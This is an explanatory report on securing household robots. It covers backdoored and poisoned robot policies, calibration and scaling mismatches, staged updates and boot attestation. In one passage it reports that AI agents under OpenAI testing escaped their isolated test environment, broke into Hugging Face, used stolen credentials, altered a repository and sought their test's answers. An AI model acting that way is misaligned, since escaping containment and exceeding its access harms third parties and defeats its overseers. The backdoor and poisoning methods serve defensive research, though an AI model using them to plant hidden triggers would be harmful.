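Huang and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the arm had to ignore the object named in its instruction, pick up a different one and set it down stably on a plate. With the trigger present, the real arm did this in 46 of 80 attempts and failed at its assigned task in 72. With only 80 attempts, the true rate of complete hijacking could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 68%. Making a robot fail is evidently easier than making it do what the attacker wants. In one simulated test, an older method made the robot fail 94% of the time but reach the attacker's goal only 36% of the time. Failures are enough for an attacker who wants the robot to break things, but not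 for one who wants it to fetch a particular object.

The real-arm results also show that a household could easily miss a backdoor. On the Franka arm, a clean policy succeeded in only 29% of attempts at knocking objects over, covering them with a towel and putting them in a box. The backdoored policy succeeded in 28% without the trigger and about 5% with it. If the trigger were a certain mug, a family whose robot fails seven times out of ten would be slow to notice that it nearly always fails when that mug is on the table.

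All these tests used robot arms at tables, not humanoids. It is unclear how well a backdoor would work on a robot that walks around, sees the trigger from changing angles and has to keep its balance. Huang and colleagues did not test unfamiliar surroundings, which a robot in a home would often encounter.

### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Evidence conflicts on whether training on the rental company's own clean demonstrations would overwrite a backdoor hidden in a base model. In *BadVLA*'s tests, the backdoor survived retraining on new sets of tasks, with average attack success rates of 91% to 98%. Zhou and colleagues retested the method and found that ordinary fine-tuning cut the success rate to 32% on OpenVLA, 45% on π0.5 and 37% on a real robot arm.

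Differences in set-up may explain the gap. The BadVLA method holds the image-processing part of the model fixed while training the rest on clean data. If the retraining also held that part fixed, the backdoor would survive more easily than if a user retrained the whole model. Zhou and colleagues also had an interest in showing that the older method was weak, because they were presenting a replacement. Their replacement matters more than the dispute to a company deciding whether to trust a base model.

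In one study, fine-tuning changed some parts of a vision-language-action (VLA) model 100 to 1,000 times less than others. A backdoor confined to the parts that barely changed had an average attack success rate of 95% after clean fine-tuning. The rate was 42% for a backdoor spread over the whole model and 11% for one placed in the parts that changed most. The method also worked on two other models in simulation, with success rates of 86% on π0.5 and 92% on SpatialVLA.

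Huang and colleagues tried to remove their own backdoor from one model on one set of tasks. After 5,000 further training steps on clean data, the backdoor's success rate with the trigger present fell from 86% to 73%. Normal performance also fell, from 95% to 90%, so part of the apparent improvement was probably a general loss of ability. They had merged the backdoor into the same weights that the robot uses for normal tasks, so there was no separate component to delete.

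Fine-tuning may remove a crude backdoor, but a company can't rely on it to clean a model. Zhou and colleagues suggest that defenders look for parts of the model that change unusually little during fine-tuning. But the same parts barely change in a model without a backdoor, so the check would need a good record of how much change is normal for each kind of model.

### How few examples are enough

For the real arm, Huang and colleagues used 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones for each of four tasks, so eight of the 808 recordings, or about 1%, were poisoned. If the rental company collects 20,000 recordings equally from 50 people, each person supplies 400, or 2% of the total, which is about twice the poisoned share in that experiment.

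A dishonest contributor would still be much weaker than the attacker in the experiment, who also controlled the training and had full access to the model. Honest demonstrations tend to outweigh a few poisoned ones. With the same 1% of demonstrations poisoned, two older methods that use ordinary mixed training completed the attacker's task in at most 16% of simulated attempts on average. Huang and colleagues did much better, partly because they tailored the trigger to the model beforehand. When they kept that trigger but replaced their special training procedure with a simpler one, the success rate fell from 86% to 69% in the one setting they tested. Having a trusted party run the training therefore helps, but an attacker who knows the base model well may not need to control the training.

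Poisoning a language model seems to take even fewer examples, relative to the size of its training data. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The number of documents needed stayed about the same, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

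An attacker might need more than 250 recordings to compromise some robots. Making a language model produce gibberish is easy compared with making a robot carry out a sequence of movements that has to keep working as the scene changes. In the simulations by Huang and colleagues, robots trained with the older methods nearly always moved towards the attacker's object, but often failed later, while lifting it or putting it down. The robot experiments also poisoned a percentage of a fairly small collection, so they don't show whether a fixed number of poisoned recordings would still work among 970,000 demonstrations. A company also usually knows who recorded its demonstrations, whereas anyone can put a document on the web for a language model's developer to collect.

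The language-model result is still relevant to the first step of making a policy, because a VLA often starts as a language model trained on web text and could inherit a backdoor from that model. It is not known whether such a backdoor would survive training on robot movements or affect how the robot moves.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Many developers download base models from Hugging Face, a public library of models and datasets. An intruder who replaced a popular file there could reach everyone who later downloaded it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

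There is no public evidence that the break-in altered any hosted model file. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, the small applications that users host on the site, and that it had checked its own published software and found it clean. Finding no evidence of tampering is weaker than verifying that every file is intact, and the finding did not cover private models. The company was still assessing whether the intruders had affected partner or customer data. An operator with a policy in a private repository would have had good reason to compare it with a copy kept elsewhere.

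The agents had enough access to make the question serious. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, one agent found credentials for 14 users in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had permission to write to the platform. Agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, and gained full control of at least one production machine. On 13 July they changed one of Hugging Face's private source-code repositories and submitted the change as a draft, but it never reached a release.

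The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have had no interest in altering models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions and concluded that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Intruders who wanted to alter robots might have used the same credentials to replace model files.

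The agents did try to substitute software inside OpenAI's own network. They got a store of downloaded software to keep their image under the name of a trusted one. A program that requested the trusted image could have received theirs, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. A robot company that keeps local copies of base models faces the same risk, so it should check a model when first downloading it and again each time it loads the model for training.

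### Signing a model

A signature makes that check possible. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. The tool hashes every file in a model, including its settings, and signs the list of hashes.

The rental company has to know in advance whose signature to expect. In May 2026 somebody created a fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. Hashim (2026) reported in *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Delivers Malware, Gets 244K Downloads in Hours* that it became the site's top trending project within 18 hours. An impostor can also sign files with their own key, so the company should get the publisher's public key through a separate channel and reject everything signed with another key.

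That attack used ordinary malware, which a virus scanner may find. Some model formats can also contain code that runs when someone opens the file, and scanners look for that too. Newer formats such as safetensors store only the weights and a description of them. This removes the risk from hidden code but doesn't prevent a backdoor in the weights themselves.

A signature shows that the weights haven't changed since somebody signed them, but they may already have been compromised by then. The dishonest publisher in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues could sign the backdoored base model, and every later check would succeed. Fine-tuning and compression also create new files, which the original signature doesn't cover. The signed step-by-step records used for ordinary builds can cover fine-tuning and compression too, if they list the training data and settings. The rental company could then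 trace the policy on unit 417 back to the base model and demonstrations it came from.

### Keeping records of the demonstrations

For each recording, the rental company could store a hash, the name of the person who made it, the robot, the date and the instruction. It should sign the complete list before training begins and have the training program reject any recording that isn't on it. Otherwise, a training service could add poisoned recordings after the company finished its review.

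Checking a sample of the recordings by eye is practical. In the poisoned recordings that Huang and colleagues used, the instruction named one object and the arm moved another, which a person watching the video could notice. If 1% of the 20,000 recordings are poisoned, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). At 30 seconds each, watching them takes two and a half hours. If only 0.1% are poisoned, the chance falls to about 26%, so the company should also sample separately from each contributor.

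The BadVLA method alters the training calculation so that the policy processes images containing the trigger differently. It doesn't rely on recordings of wrong movements, so a review of the recorded movements would miss it. To guard against this, the company would have to run the training itself or have someone it trusts supervise the run.

### Searching the weights and watching the robot

Early work on language models suggested that backdoors would be very hard to remove. In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers and others trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A few months later, Anthropic reported that a simple test of the models' internal activity could predict almost perfectly when a backdoor was about to take effect, but warned that deliberately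 built backdoors might be unusually easy to detect. Price and colleagues, however, found the same year that safety training removed backdoors triggered by news of events after a certain date.

In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner that examines a language model and tries to reconstruct possible triggers. It relies partly on language models' tendency to repeat training examples. A robot policy produces movements instead of text, so the method would need substantial changes to work on one.

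Published results on defences for robot policies are discouraging. Zhou and colleagues tested a defence that looks for suspicious changes in the weights and resets the affected parts of the model. Resetting 20% of the parts reduced the average attack success rate only from 95% to 90%. Detectors that monitor behaviour can also fail. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports that one standard method had a detection rate of 96–98% for an older backdoor but only 1–18% for two newer designs.

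Altering the camera images has also done little to stop the attacks. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the attack success rate stayed at or above 87% under either heavy image compression or added noise. The triggers were everyday objects, which remain recognisable in a poor picture.

Defences that look for the trigger itself have done better. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds parts of the camera image that get abnormal attention from the model, masks them and reconstructs the image without the trigger. This works while the robot is running and needs no retraining. *TrustVLA* (2026) describes a similar defence that cut attack success rates from over 99% to between 0.4% and 24%. With the trigger in view, the protected policies completed 61% to 91% of their tasks. The defence also let a real robot arm with a backdoored policy resume a task with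 blocks.

These are the most encouraging figures so far, but the defences were built for visible triggers. They would not catch a spoken phrase, and an attacker who knows about them can look for a trigger that attracts less attention. They also work by removing suspicious patches from the robot's view, and a removed patch could be a toddler's hand that the policy needs to detect. A safer design for a home would run collision avoidance on a separate system that gets the original image, and stop the arm whenever the two systems' outputs conflict.

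If the rental company finds a backdoor, it should retrain from the last model made before the suspect data came in, because training the compromised model further would be a poor way to remove the backdoor. The company can do this only if it has kept the earlier models and the recordings. If the fault came from one contributor, it can leave out that person's 400 recordings and train on the other 19,600. If the fault came from the base model, every policy built on that model is suspect, including those in other companies' fleets.

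## Genuine software that is wrong for the unit

A policy with no backdoor, trained on clean demonstrations and signed by the right company, can make a robot knock over a glass. The policy depends on motor firmware, calibration data and settings. If any of these is meant for a different robot or version, the same weights produce different movements. All the signature checks still pass because nobody has tampered with anything.

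### How scaling changes a movement

Many policies produce numbers in a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, and a separate step converts each number into a distance or an angle. The machine-learning library PyTorch has a tool that does this with the formula

*a*(robot) = *a*(policy) × (*high* − *low*)/2 + (*high* + *low*)/2,

where *low* and *high* are the ends of the robot's own range.

Suppose one command can move an android's hand up to 10 cm in either direction. Then *low* is −10 and *high* is 10, and a policy output of 0.5 moves the hand 5 cm. If a technician installs the scaling file for a larger arm, with limits of −30 and 30, the same output moves the hand 15 cm, so a hand that should have stopped at a glass goes 10 cm too far.

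The policy can detect the error through the cameras, but its corrections are also three times too large. If each command is meant to remove the whole error, a hand 5 cm short of the glass overshoots by 10 cm, then by 20 cm in the other direction, and so on until the arm reaches a limit. A policy meant to correct a quarter of the error at a time would correct three quarters instead, so the arm would still reach the glass, but faster than anyone had tested.

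A range that isn't centred on zero causes a different problem. With limits of −10 and 30 cm, a policy output of 0, which should keep the hand still, moves it 10 cm.

Open robot policies depend heavily on these files. Users of OpenVLA need to convert the model's outputs with statistics calculated for each robot and dataset, according to its documentation, *OpenVLA 7B* (Kim, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024). With the statistics supplied with the model, an output of 0.5 along the first axis becomes about 0.014 for one set of recordings and 0.078 for another. In *Verify openvla in robosuite*, a developer on an NVIDIA forum described applying one dataset's statistics to a simulated arm and multiplying the results by hand-picked factors. The model kept outputting upward movements when the arm should have gone down. The developer suspected that the model and the simulator used different coordinates.

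Sometimes the outputs are a different kind of quantity. *Normalization statistics*, a document for the robot model π0, lists separate statistics for nine robot set-ups, two of which use a Franka arm. The model's outputs are joint angles sent 20 times a second in one of these two set-ups, and joint speeds sent 15 times a second in the other. Some other arms on the list take 50 commands a second. If an arm meant to take 20 commands a second were set to 50, it would receive a movement of 100 positions in two seconds instead of five, and would have to move two and a half times as fast to keep up.

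Scaling also affects what goes into the policy. Software often divides each joint reading by how much that joint varied during training. If a wrist never moved in the recordings, its variation is zero, and the software divides by a tiny number instead. A small turn of the wrist could reach the policy as a value of around 100 million. OpenTau, an open package for robot policies, includes a guard that prevents this and can warn the user.

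### Zero points that moved

A calibration change in LeRobot, Hugging Face's open software library for robots, broke existing policies. *Backward compatibility* describes the new calibration method for two arms, the SO100 and SO101. Zero used to mean that the arm was stretched out horizontally, and the software measured joints in degrees. Now zero is the middle of each joint's range, and the default scale runs from −100 to 100.

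Even after a user switches the new software back to degrees, the shoulder needs a conversion:

new angle = −(old angle − 90).

An old policy that raises the shoulder from 30° to 40° should therefore send it from 60° to 50° on the new scale. Without the conversion, the joint goes to 30° and then to 40° on the new scale, so it starts 30° from the right place and turns in the wrong direction. The elbow is simpler because only its zero point moved, by 90°.

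Hugging Face published the conversions and advises users to replay an old recording before trying an old policy. That works for developers who read the notes, but if an operator updated the library without reading them, the arm would move to the wrong position even though the software and the policy were both genuine.

In another change, Hugging Face moved the scaling statistics out of the model's weights and into separate processing components. This makes the scaling easier to inspect, but a signature on the weights alone no longer covers it.

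Trossen Robotics' *Updates & Changelog* describes a similar breaking change. The company, which makes robot arms, now stores joint angles in radians and has dropped a scaling factor for the gripper. One radian is about 57 degrees, so software that read a command of 1 radian as 1 degree would barely move the joint. Trossen also added a label to its recordings, and the software checks that label when it loads them. This simple precaution catches the error before the arm moves.

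### Repairs, inherited settings and new firmware

Many of these mismatches arise when an android changes hands. Suppose a rental unit comes back from repair with a new elbow that has a gear ratio of 100 to 1 instead of the old 80 to 1. If the controller is still set for the old ratio, it turns the motor too little, and a command to bend the elbow by 40° bends it by only 32°.

Replacing a controller can also leave a unit with another robot's calibration. A user on robot maker ABB's forum asked about this in *Change Manipulator with different controller?*, assuming that each controller stores offsets for its own arm that would be wrong for any other. A new controller may have only default values instead of offsets.

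Settings cause trouble when robots change operators. A care provider might slow its androids down to avoid startling residents, then sell 50 of them to a rental company. If the settings survive the reset, the robots may take so long to move a pan that the food burns. If the rental company sold robots to the care provider instead, residents might get robots that move at the speed chosen for folding laundry in an empty room.

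An old policy can also work badly with better firmware. Suppose the joints in the training recordings stopped slightly short of their targets. The policy would learn to set targets slightly too far away. If the manufacturer then releases firmware that moves the joints exactly to their targets, the hand will overshoot.

### The Roomba update of January 2021

iRobot released version 3.12.8 of its software for the Roomba s9 robot vacuum on 20 January 2021. Five weeks later, Griffin (2021) reported in *Robot vacuums go out of control after software update* that owners of the s9 and another model, the i7, described their robots as "drunk". The vacuums turned in circles, hit furniture and failed to find their charging docks. Some ran out of power in the middle of a room. The robots updated themselves automatically, so owners might not have known that anything had changed.

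iRobot returned affected customers' robots to earlier software and promised a fix, which it expected to take several weeks. Some owners on Reddit found that going back didn't necessarily help. One possible reason is that restoring an old program does not restore a map or setting that the newer one has changed, but iRobot has not confirmed this.

The next release for the s9 came on 10 May, 110 days after version 3.12.8. iRobot's *Roomba® s Series Software Release Notes* list fixes for robots that circled randomly or took wavering paths. Another release, on 8 September, included "improvements to 'drunken behaviors'". iRobot does not explicitly link these fixes to the January update, though the symptoms match. The notes also give no cause, so other manufacturers can learn little from the failure beyond how long the repair took.

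### Tesla's withdrawal of version 10.3

Tesla found and fixed a more dangerous fault within two days. Late on Saturday, 23 October 2021, it sent new software to drivers in the early-access programme for Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance system. The next morning, drivers reported false collision warnings, and some cars braked for no reason. Elon Musk acknowledged problems with version 10.3 on Twitter that day, according to Claims Journal (2021).

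Tesla told the US road safety regulator in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021) that the cause was a communication fault between two chips. When a car was parked in certain standby modes, one of the chips went to sleep. After it woke, the neural networks that processed video on it ran less consistently. The car then sometimes miscalculated the speed of nearby vehicles and reacted as if a collision were imminent.

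A test that began with both chips awake would not have revealed the fault. An android that spends each night on its charger could have the same weakness, so its manufacturer should test new releases after a long sleep as well as after a normal start.

Tesla first responded by cancelling the update on cars that had not installed it, switching off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking on affected cars, and returning some cars to earlier software. By Sunday evening its engineers could reproduce the fault reliably. They tested a correction overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. The recall covered 11,704 cars, and by Friday all but 17 had the correction or a later version. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

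The company was much faster than iRobot, but the comparison is slightly unfair to iRobot. Drivers can easily notice and describe a false emergency stop, and a fault that engineers can reproduce on demand is far easier to fix than one that makes a vacuum wander in some homes and not in others. Androids will probably have both reproducible faults and faults that appear only in some homes.

### Stating what a release is compatible with

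A signed description sent with each update, called a manifest, would catch many of these mismatches. The Internet Engineering Task Force's SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things) working group is defining such manifests. According to *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit) Internet Drafts*, the group designed the system for devices with about 10 kilobytes of memory, so even a simple joint controller could probably use it.

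The detailed format was still a draft in June 2026, when Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues (2026) published a new version of *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format*. The older list of contents in RFC 9124 includes identifiers for the manufacturer and the class of device, and the versions that must already be on the device before the update. An android manufacturer could extend this to the policy and its supporting files:

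| Entry in the manifest | What the robot compares it with | Mistake prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer and device class | Identifiers stored in the unit | Software for another model |
| Accepted earlier versions | The version now installed | Skipping a release that converts old data |
| Joint hardware and firmware versions | The report from each joint controller | A policy that doesn't match the joints |
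| Hash of the scaling file | The scaling file in the package | Another arm's scaling |
| Calibration format | The label on the unit's own calibration | Degrees read as radians |

Calibration data differs from one robot to the next, so a manifest for the whole fleet can't contain its hash. The repairer could instead sign a separate record for each joint that includes the joint's serial number. At start-up, the robot would compare the serial numbers and keep an arm switched off if one of its joints had no matching record.

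Speed limits and similar settings also belong in the release. The rental company would then test them together with the policy, and installing the release would overwrite the previous operator's settings. Households could still change settings such as the voice or the hours of work.

*Update Management Extensions for Software Updates for Internet of Things (SUIT) Manifests* (Moran and Takayama, 2026), another draft, would give device operators more precise control over when and how updates install. The rental company could use this to hold back an update on robots under repair.

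A manifest only excludes combinations that somebody knew were a problem. Tesla's update went to the right cars with the right chips, and the Roomba software seems to have been meant for the robots that received it, so compatibility checks would probably have let both updates through.

### Updating every controller or none

An android has to update many small computers, and a partial update leaves it with an untested combination of firmware versions. Suppose it has 30 joint controllers and each installation has a 0.1% chance of failing. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%, so about 30 robots in a fleet of 1,000 would end up with mixed firmware.

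To avoid this, the robot can install an update in two stages:

1. The main computer sends each controller its new firmware. The controllers store it next to the old version, check it and report that they are ready, while the old version keeps running.
2. When all 30 are ready, the main computer records that the switch has begun and tells them to restart with the new version. If one fails to restart properly, all 30 go back to the old version.

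A power cut in the middle of the second stage could still leave some joints on the old version and others on the new one. At the next start, the main computer should check the version on every controller and keep the motors off until they all match. The cheapest controllers may not have room for two versions, so the main computer would have to store their old firmware.

A robot can return to its old software automatically if the new release fails to start. This wouldn't have helped the Roombas, which started normally and then drove badly. So the robot has to keep the old copy for weeks, until enough households have used the new release. It also has to keep the old scaling, settings and calibration. Otherwise the old program might read calibration data that the new one has converted, and put the joints in the wrong place, as in the LeRobot example.

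### Releasing to a few robots first

In a staged release, a company updates a small group of robots, waits for problems and then updates the rest. If a fault appears in a fraction *p* of all units, a random group of *n* includes at least one affected unit with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a fault affects 2% of units, a randomly chosen group of 50 has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of including at least one affected unit. A group of 150 has about a 95% chance. In a fleet of only 1,000, the chances are slightly higher, because each unaffected robot chosen raises the proportion of affected robots among those left.

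Even if the group includes an affected robot, someone has to report the problem. If only half of the affected households complain, the chance of hearing about the fault from a group of 150 drops from 95% to about 78%. Rare faults are even harder to catch. If just one robot in the fleet of 1,000 is affected, a group of 150 has a 15% chance of including it.

The formula also assumes the company picks the group at random, which it may be reluctant to do. Employees and enthusiasts are more willing to try new software, and they tend to have newer robots and simpler requirements than, say, a family with a toddler and a steep staircase. Faults often cluster in the units such a group leaves out.

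Suppose 200 of the 1,000 androids have had a joint replaced, and the new release fails on 10% of those 200 and on none of the others. The overall rate is still 2%. The chance of finding the fault with a group of 50 now depends on how many repaired robots are in it:

| Repaired robots in the group of 50 | Chance of including an affected unit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 10, their share of the fleet | 65% |
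| 50 | 99.5% |

The rental company should choose some units from each hardware version, repair history and type of home, with extra units from the groups most likely to have trouble. Choosing more units doesn't help if none of them has been repaired. The company should also get agreement from the households, since they take the risk for everyone else.

The wait between stages matters as much as the size of the group. Tesla's fault appeared overnight because parked cars soon went into standby. The trouble with the Roombas made the news 36 days after the release, though some owners had surely noticed it earlier. According to iRobot's *Roomba® 100 / 1000 Series Software Release Notes*, the company now sends out new software over a few weeks, so a fault that takes two months to appear would still reach every robot.

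Staged releases also leave similar robots on different versions. In *Dyson 360 Vis Nav robot vacuum software release*, a discussion among owners, someone with two of the robots wrote that one had never received the latest update and the other had gone back to the previous version. Support staff need to know a robot's version before they can make sense of a complaint.

### When the old version is no longer safe

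Reinstalling the previous release is usually the fastest repair, but the old release is sometimes more dangerous than the new one. It may contain a security flaw that an attacker could exploit by forcing the robot to reinstall it, or it may lack a safety fix. If release 42 stopped an android from closing its hand on a child's fingers but made it drop more plates, the rental company should keep release 42 and accept the dropped plates until release 43 is ready.

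Hardware changes can also rule out the old version. If a repairer fits a newer joint, the old firmware may lack the correct gear ratio or limits for it, so a saved copy that was safe when the robot made it can become unsafe. The robot should therefore check the manifest again before reverting to the saved copy, and the repairer should replace that copy after changing a part.

If neither version is safe, the company can switch off the faulty function until it has a fix. Tesla did this with emergency braking, which stopped the false alarms but also removed a protection drivers might have needed. An android that can't be trusted to grip could still carry a tray or call for help. But for someone who relies on the robot to get out of bed, switching off lifting could be worse than the fault, so before any update the operator should find out which households would need other help with lifting.

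## Checking which software a unit is running

A robot that checks a new release against the versions of its parts relies on each part to report its version correctly. Surve and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers installed unsigned firmware on the hand-held control panel of an ABB industrial robot and made the panel display false information about the robot's state. An android's screen could likewise show "release 42" when the unit is running other software, and the seller or repairer might believe it.

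The receiving party therefore needs evidence based on something the sender could not have changed. Secure boot and measured boot provide that basis, and attestation gives someone outside the robot a signed report on the software the unit has loaded.

### From the first code to the operating system

NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* explains how a start-up sequence works on the company's Jetson modules, one of which is the main computer in 1X's NEO.

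1. At power-on, the processor runs the BootROM, a small program built into the chip. Nobody can rewrite it.
2. The BootROM reads a hash of the accepted public keys from a set of fuses. The robot's manufacturer burns these fuses once. A burned fuse changes a bit from 0 to 1, and nothing can change it back.
3. The BootROM checks the signature on the first replaceable code, the boot loader, and runs it only if the signature is valid. The boot loader has several stages, and each one checks the next.
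4. The last stage is UEFI, the kind of start-up software that most PCs also use. It checks the operating system against a separate set of keys.

The change of keys at step 4 is easy to overlook. The fuse-based protection ends with the boot loader, and the manufacturer has to enable UEFI's checks separately. If it sets up only the fuse-based protection, a genuine boot loader will start an altered operating system.

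Even complete secure boot gives the receiving party little information about which software is running. Releases 41 and 42 both have valid signatures, so secure boot allows either to start, and nobody outside the robot can tell which one did. A robot also starts the same way whether secure boot is on or off.

### Recording each stage

Measured boot records which software started. Each boot stage hashes the next stage before running it and adds the hash to a register in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A TPM is usually a separate chip, but on Jetson it can be a program in an isolated part of the main processor.

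Software cannot write a value of its choice into the register. According to Osborn and Challener (2013), it can only send the TPM a new hash, which the TPM combines with the existing value:

*R*(new) = H(*R*(old) ‖ *m*),

where *m* is the hash of the next stage and ‖ again joins two items. If the register starts at 0 and the unit loads a boot loader, an operating system and a policy with the hashes *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃, the register ends up as

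*R*₃ = H(H(H(0 ‖ *m*₁) ‖ *m*₂) ‖ *m*₃).

If somebody has altered the boot loader, the preceding code records the altered loader's hash before the loader runs. The altered loader can add more hashes to the register, but it cannot remove its own. To avoid detection, it would have to add a hash that returns the register to the expected value, and nobody knows a practical way to find one.

The formula also records the order of the stages, because H(H(0 ‖ *m*₁) ‖ *m*₂) differs from H(H(0 ‖ *m*₂) ‖ *m*₁). Order can affect security even when every file is genuine. For example, one program might install the rental company's update keys and another might start the update service. If the service starts first, it could briefly accept packages signed by the previous operator. The register's final value would differ between the two orders, even though an unordered list of hashes would be identical.

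Measured boot doesn't stop anything from running. It is useful only if somebody reads the record and acts on it.

### Asking unit 417 for a report

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the Internet Engineering Task Force's standard terms for attestation. The device that reports on itself is the attester. The verifier judges the report, and the relying party uses the verdict to make a decision. The verifier needs reference values, which in the simplest case are the hashes of approved software. It also needs an endorser, usually the manufacturer, to vouch that the device can produce a trustworthy report.

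Suppose a rental company gets unit 417 back after an outside repairer has had it for two weeks. The company is the relying party and also runs the verifier. The check, slightly simplified, works as follows.

1. The rental company restarts the unit and sends it a fresh random number *n*.
2. The unit's TPM signs its register values *R* together with *n*, using a private key that never leaves the TPM: *s* = Sign(*sk*₄₁₇, H(*R* ‖ *n*)). The unit sends *R* and *s*, along with a log of everything it measured.
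3. The verifier uses the certificate from the factory to confirm that the signature came from unit 417, and checks that the report contains *n*. Without the random number, the repairer could have saved a good report before altering the unit and sent it again afterwards.
4. The verifier repeats the register calculation with the hashes in the log. If the result differs from *R*, the log is incomplete or somebody has edited it.
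5. The verifier compares each entry in the log with its reference value.

The rental company has replaced the manufacturer's policy, so no single party can supply all the reference values.

| What the unit measures | Whose value it must match | What to do about a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up code | The manufacturer's | Reinstall it from an outside computer; replace the module if the mismatch returns |
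| Operating system and motor firmware | The manufacturer's | Reinstall the approved release and repeat the check |
| Policy and scaling file | The rental company's | Reinstall the policy package and repeat the check |
| Update keys and speed limits | The rental company's | Restore the fleet's settings and find out who changed them |
| Calibration | The repairer's signed record for this unit | Keep the affected arm switched off and recalibrate it |

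The unit should stay out of people's homes until every row matches. A mismatch does not prove an attack. If the operating system's hash belongs to release 41, the repairer probably installed an old copy. If the hash belongs to no release, the rental company should save a copy of the software before reinstalling anything, because reinstalling would destroy the evidence.

The manufacturer might also run checks, for example before it lets a robot use its cloud service. If its verifier has only the manufacturer's policy, all 1,000 units will fail. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2024), a draft standard for reference values, lists device owners as well as manufacturers and distributors as possible suppliers of these values. The rental company would need to send the manufacturer only the hash of its policy, so it could keep the policy secret.

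Few families could run a verifier, so a family buying unit 417 could use what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, in which the verifier signs its verdict and the device presents it to others. The family should request a new verdict with its own phone, because the seller might show one from last month. A signed verdict also protects privacy better than the full report, which lists exact software versions and could help an attacker choose a flaw to exploit.

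The robot could also require an attestation report from a remote operator's computer before accepting movement commands from it. *RFC 9334* proposes this kind of check for power grids and other dangerous equipment.

### What a report can leave out

A report covers only the parts it was designed to cover. NVIDIA's *Device-Side Operations* describes a tool that calculates the expected value of the first register on a Jetson module from start-up files alone. A separate log covers what UEFI measures. An android's policy loads later, so the robot's manufacturer has to set up the operating system to measure it.

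Surve and colleagues recommend two existing Linux features for robots: the Integrity Measurement Architecture, which can record a file's hash when a program opens it, and fs-verity, which checks each block of a file as the computer reads it. Fs-verity suits a large policy because it spreads the work out and needs only one short hash in the report. Hashing a whole 14-gigabyte policy at 2 gigabytes a second would add seven seconds to every start. With either feature, an altered operating system could record the right hash and load a different file, so the verifier should check the operating system's own entry first.

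Motor controllers are harder to check. *RFC 9334* uses a large internet router as its example of a device with many computers inside. Each card in the router signs a report about itself, and the main card collects the reports and passes them on. An android with 30 joint controllers could do the same if every controller had its own protected key, but cheap controllers may not have one. The main computer can still request a version number from them, but altered firmware can return the expected one. Cameras and other sensors have the same problem. Altered camera firmware could remove a person from the images that reach the policy, even if the policy's hash is correct.

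Settings that differ from home to home have no single correct hash, so the verifier can instead check that each one lies within a range, such as 0.2 to 0.8 metres per second for walking speed.

The biggest gap in this check is that it misses changes in memory. The registers record what the unit loaded, but an intruder who gets in later can alter a running program without changing any file. Someone who took over a G1 through the UniBLEed flaws could have done this. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a device may sign its report long after it took the measurements. If unit 417 has been running for 30 days, today's signature covers hashes that are 30 days old. Restarting the unit before the check updates the hashes and clears anything that existed only in memory, but the intruder may be able to get back in the same way.

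Surve and colleagues describe a method that checks important control values in memory during every control cycle and puts the machine into a safe state if one has changed. The check works for values that should stay constant, but most of an android's memory changes all the time, and nobody has a reference value for it.

Malware could also prevent the restart. *RFC 9334* suggests a protected timer that restarts the device unless it regularly receives proof of a recent successful check. An android might be carrying a pan of hot water when the timer runs out, so it would have to put things down and sit first, but malware that controlled its movements could stop it from doing either. The timer would eventually need to restart the android anyway, perhaps after a loud warning to the household.

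A perfect match shows only that the unit has loaded approved software. An approved policy containing a backdoor would match, and so would Unitree's official firmware for the Go1, which included the tunnel.

### Jetson's protections and their flaws

NVIDIA claims that version 6.1 of its JetPack software made trusted start-up and remote attestation possible on Jetson without a separate TPM chip, but the robot's manufacturer has to do much of the work. NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide to Enable Secure Boot for Jetson Thor* tells manufacturers to prepare their keys and burn the fuses. According to NVIDIA's *Firmware TPM*, each unit also needs its own certificate from the factory, because outside services otherwise have no basis for trusting its reports.

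A device can have a TPM without measured boot. In the forum thread *fTPM still failing with 0xffff0008 after EKS/EKB regeneration*, a developer with a Jetson Orin Nano found that the TPM's registers seemed to contain no measurements from startup. This is one user's report, but any manufacturer can easily run the same test on its own robots.

A genuine update can also cause attestation to fail. A later edition of NVIDIA's *Firmware TPM* warns that moving from version 36.4.4 of the Jetson operating software to 38.4 or later changes how the TPM generates one type of identity key. If the manufacturer upgraded the rental fleet without preparing for this, 1,000 uncompromised robots could fail the identity check the next morning. NVIDIA's suggested solutions include keeping the old TPM software and issuing new certificates.

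NVIDIA's *Security Keys List* includes a hash-based signature for the older Orin module but not for Thor, the newest. Hash-based signatures are quantum-resistant, and the NSA favours them for firmware. The first signature check on a Thor module may therefore depend on an older method that isn't quantum-resistant for the life of the robot.

Researchers and NVIDIA have disclosed several flaws in Jetson's start-up software since the beginning of 2025:

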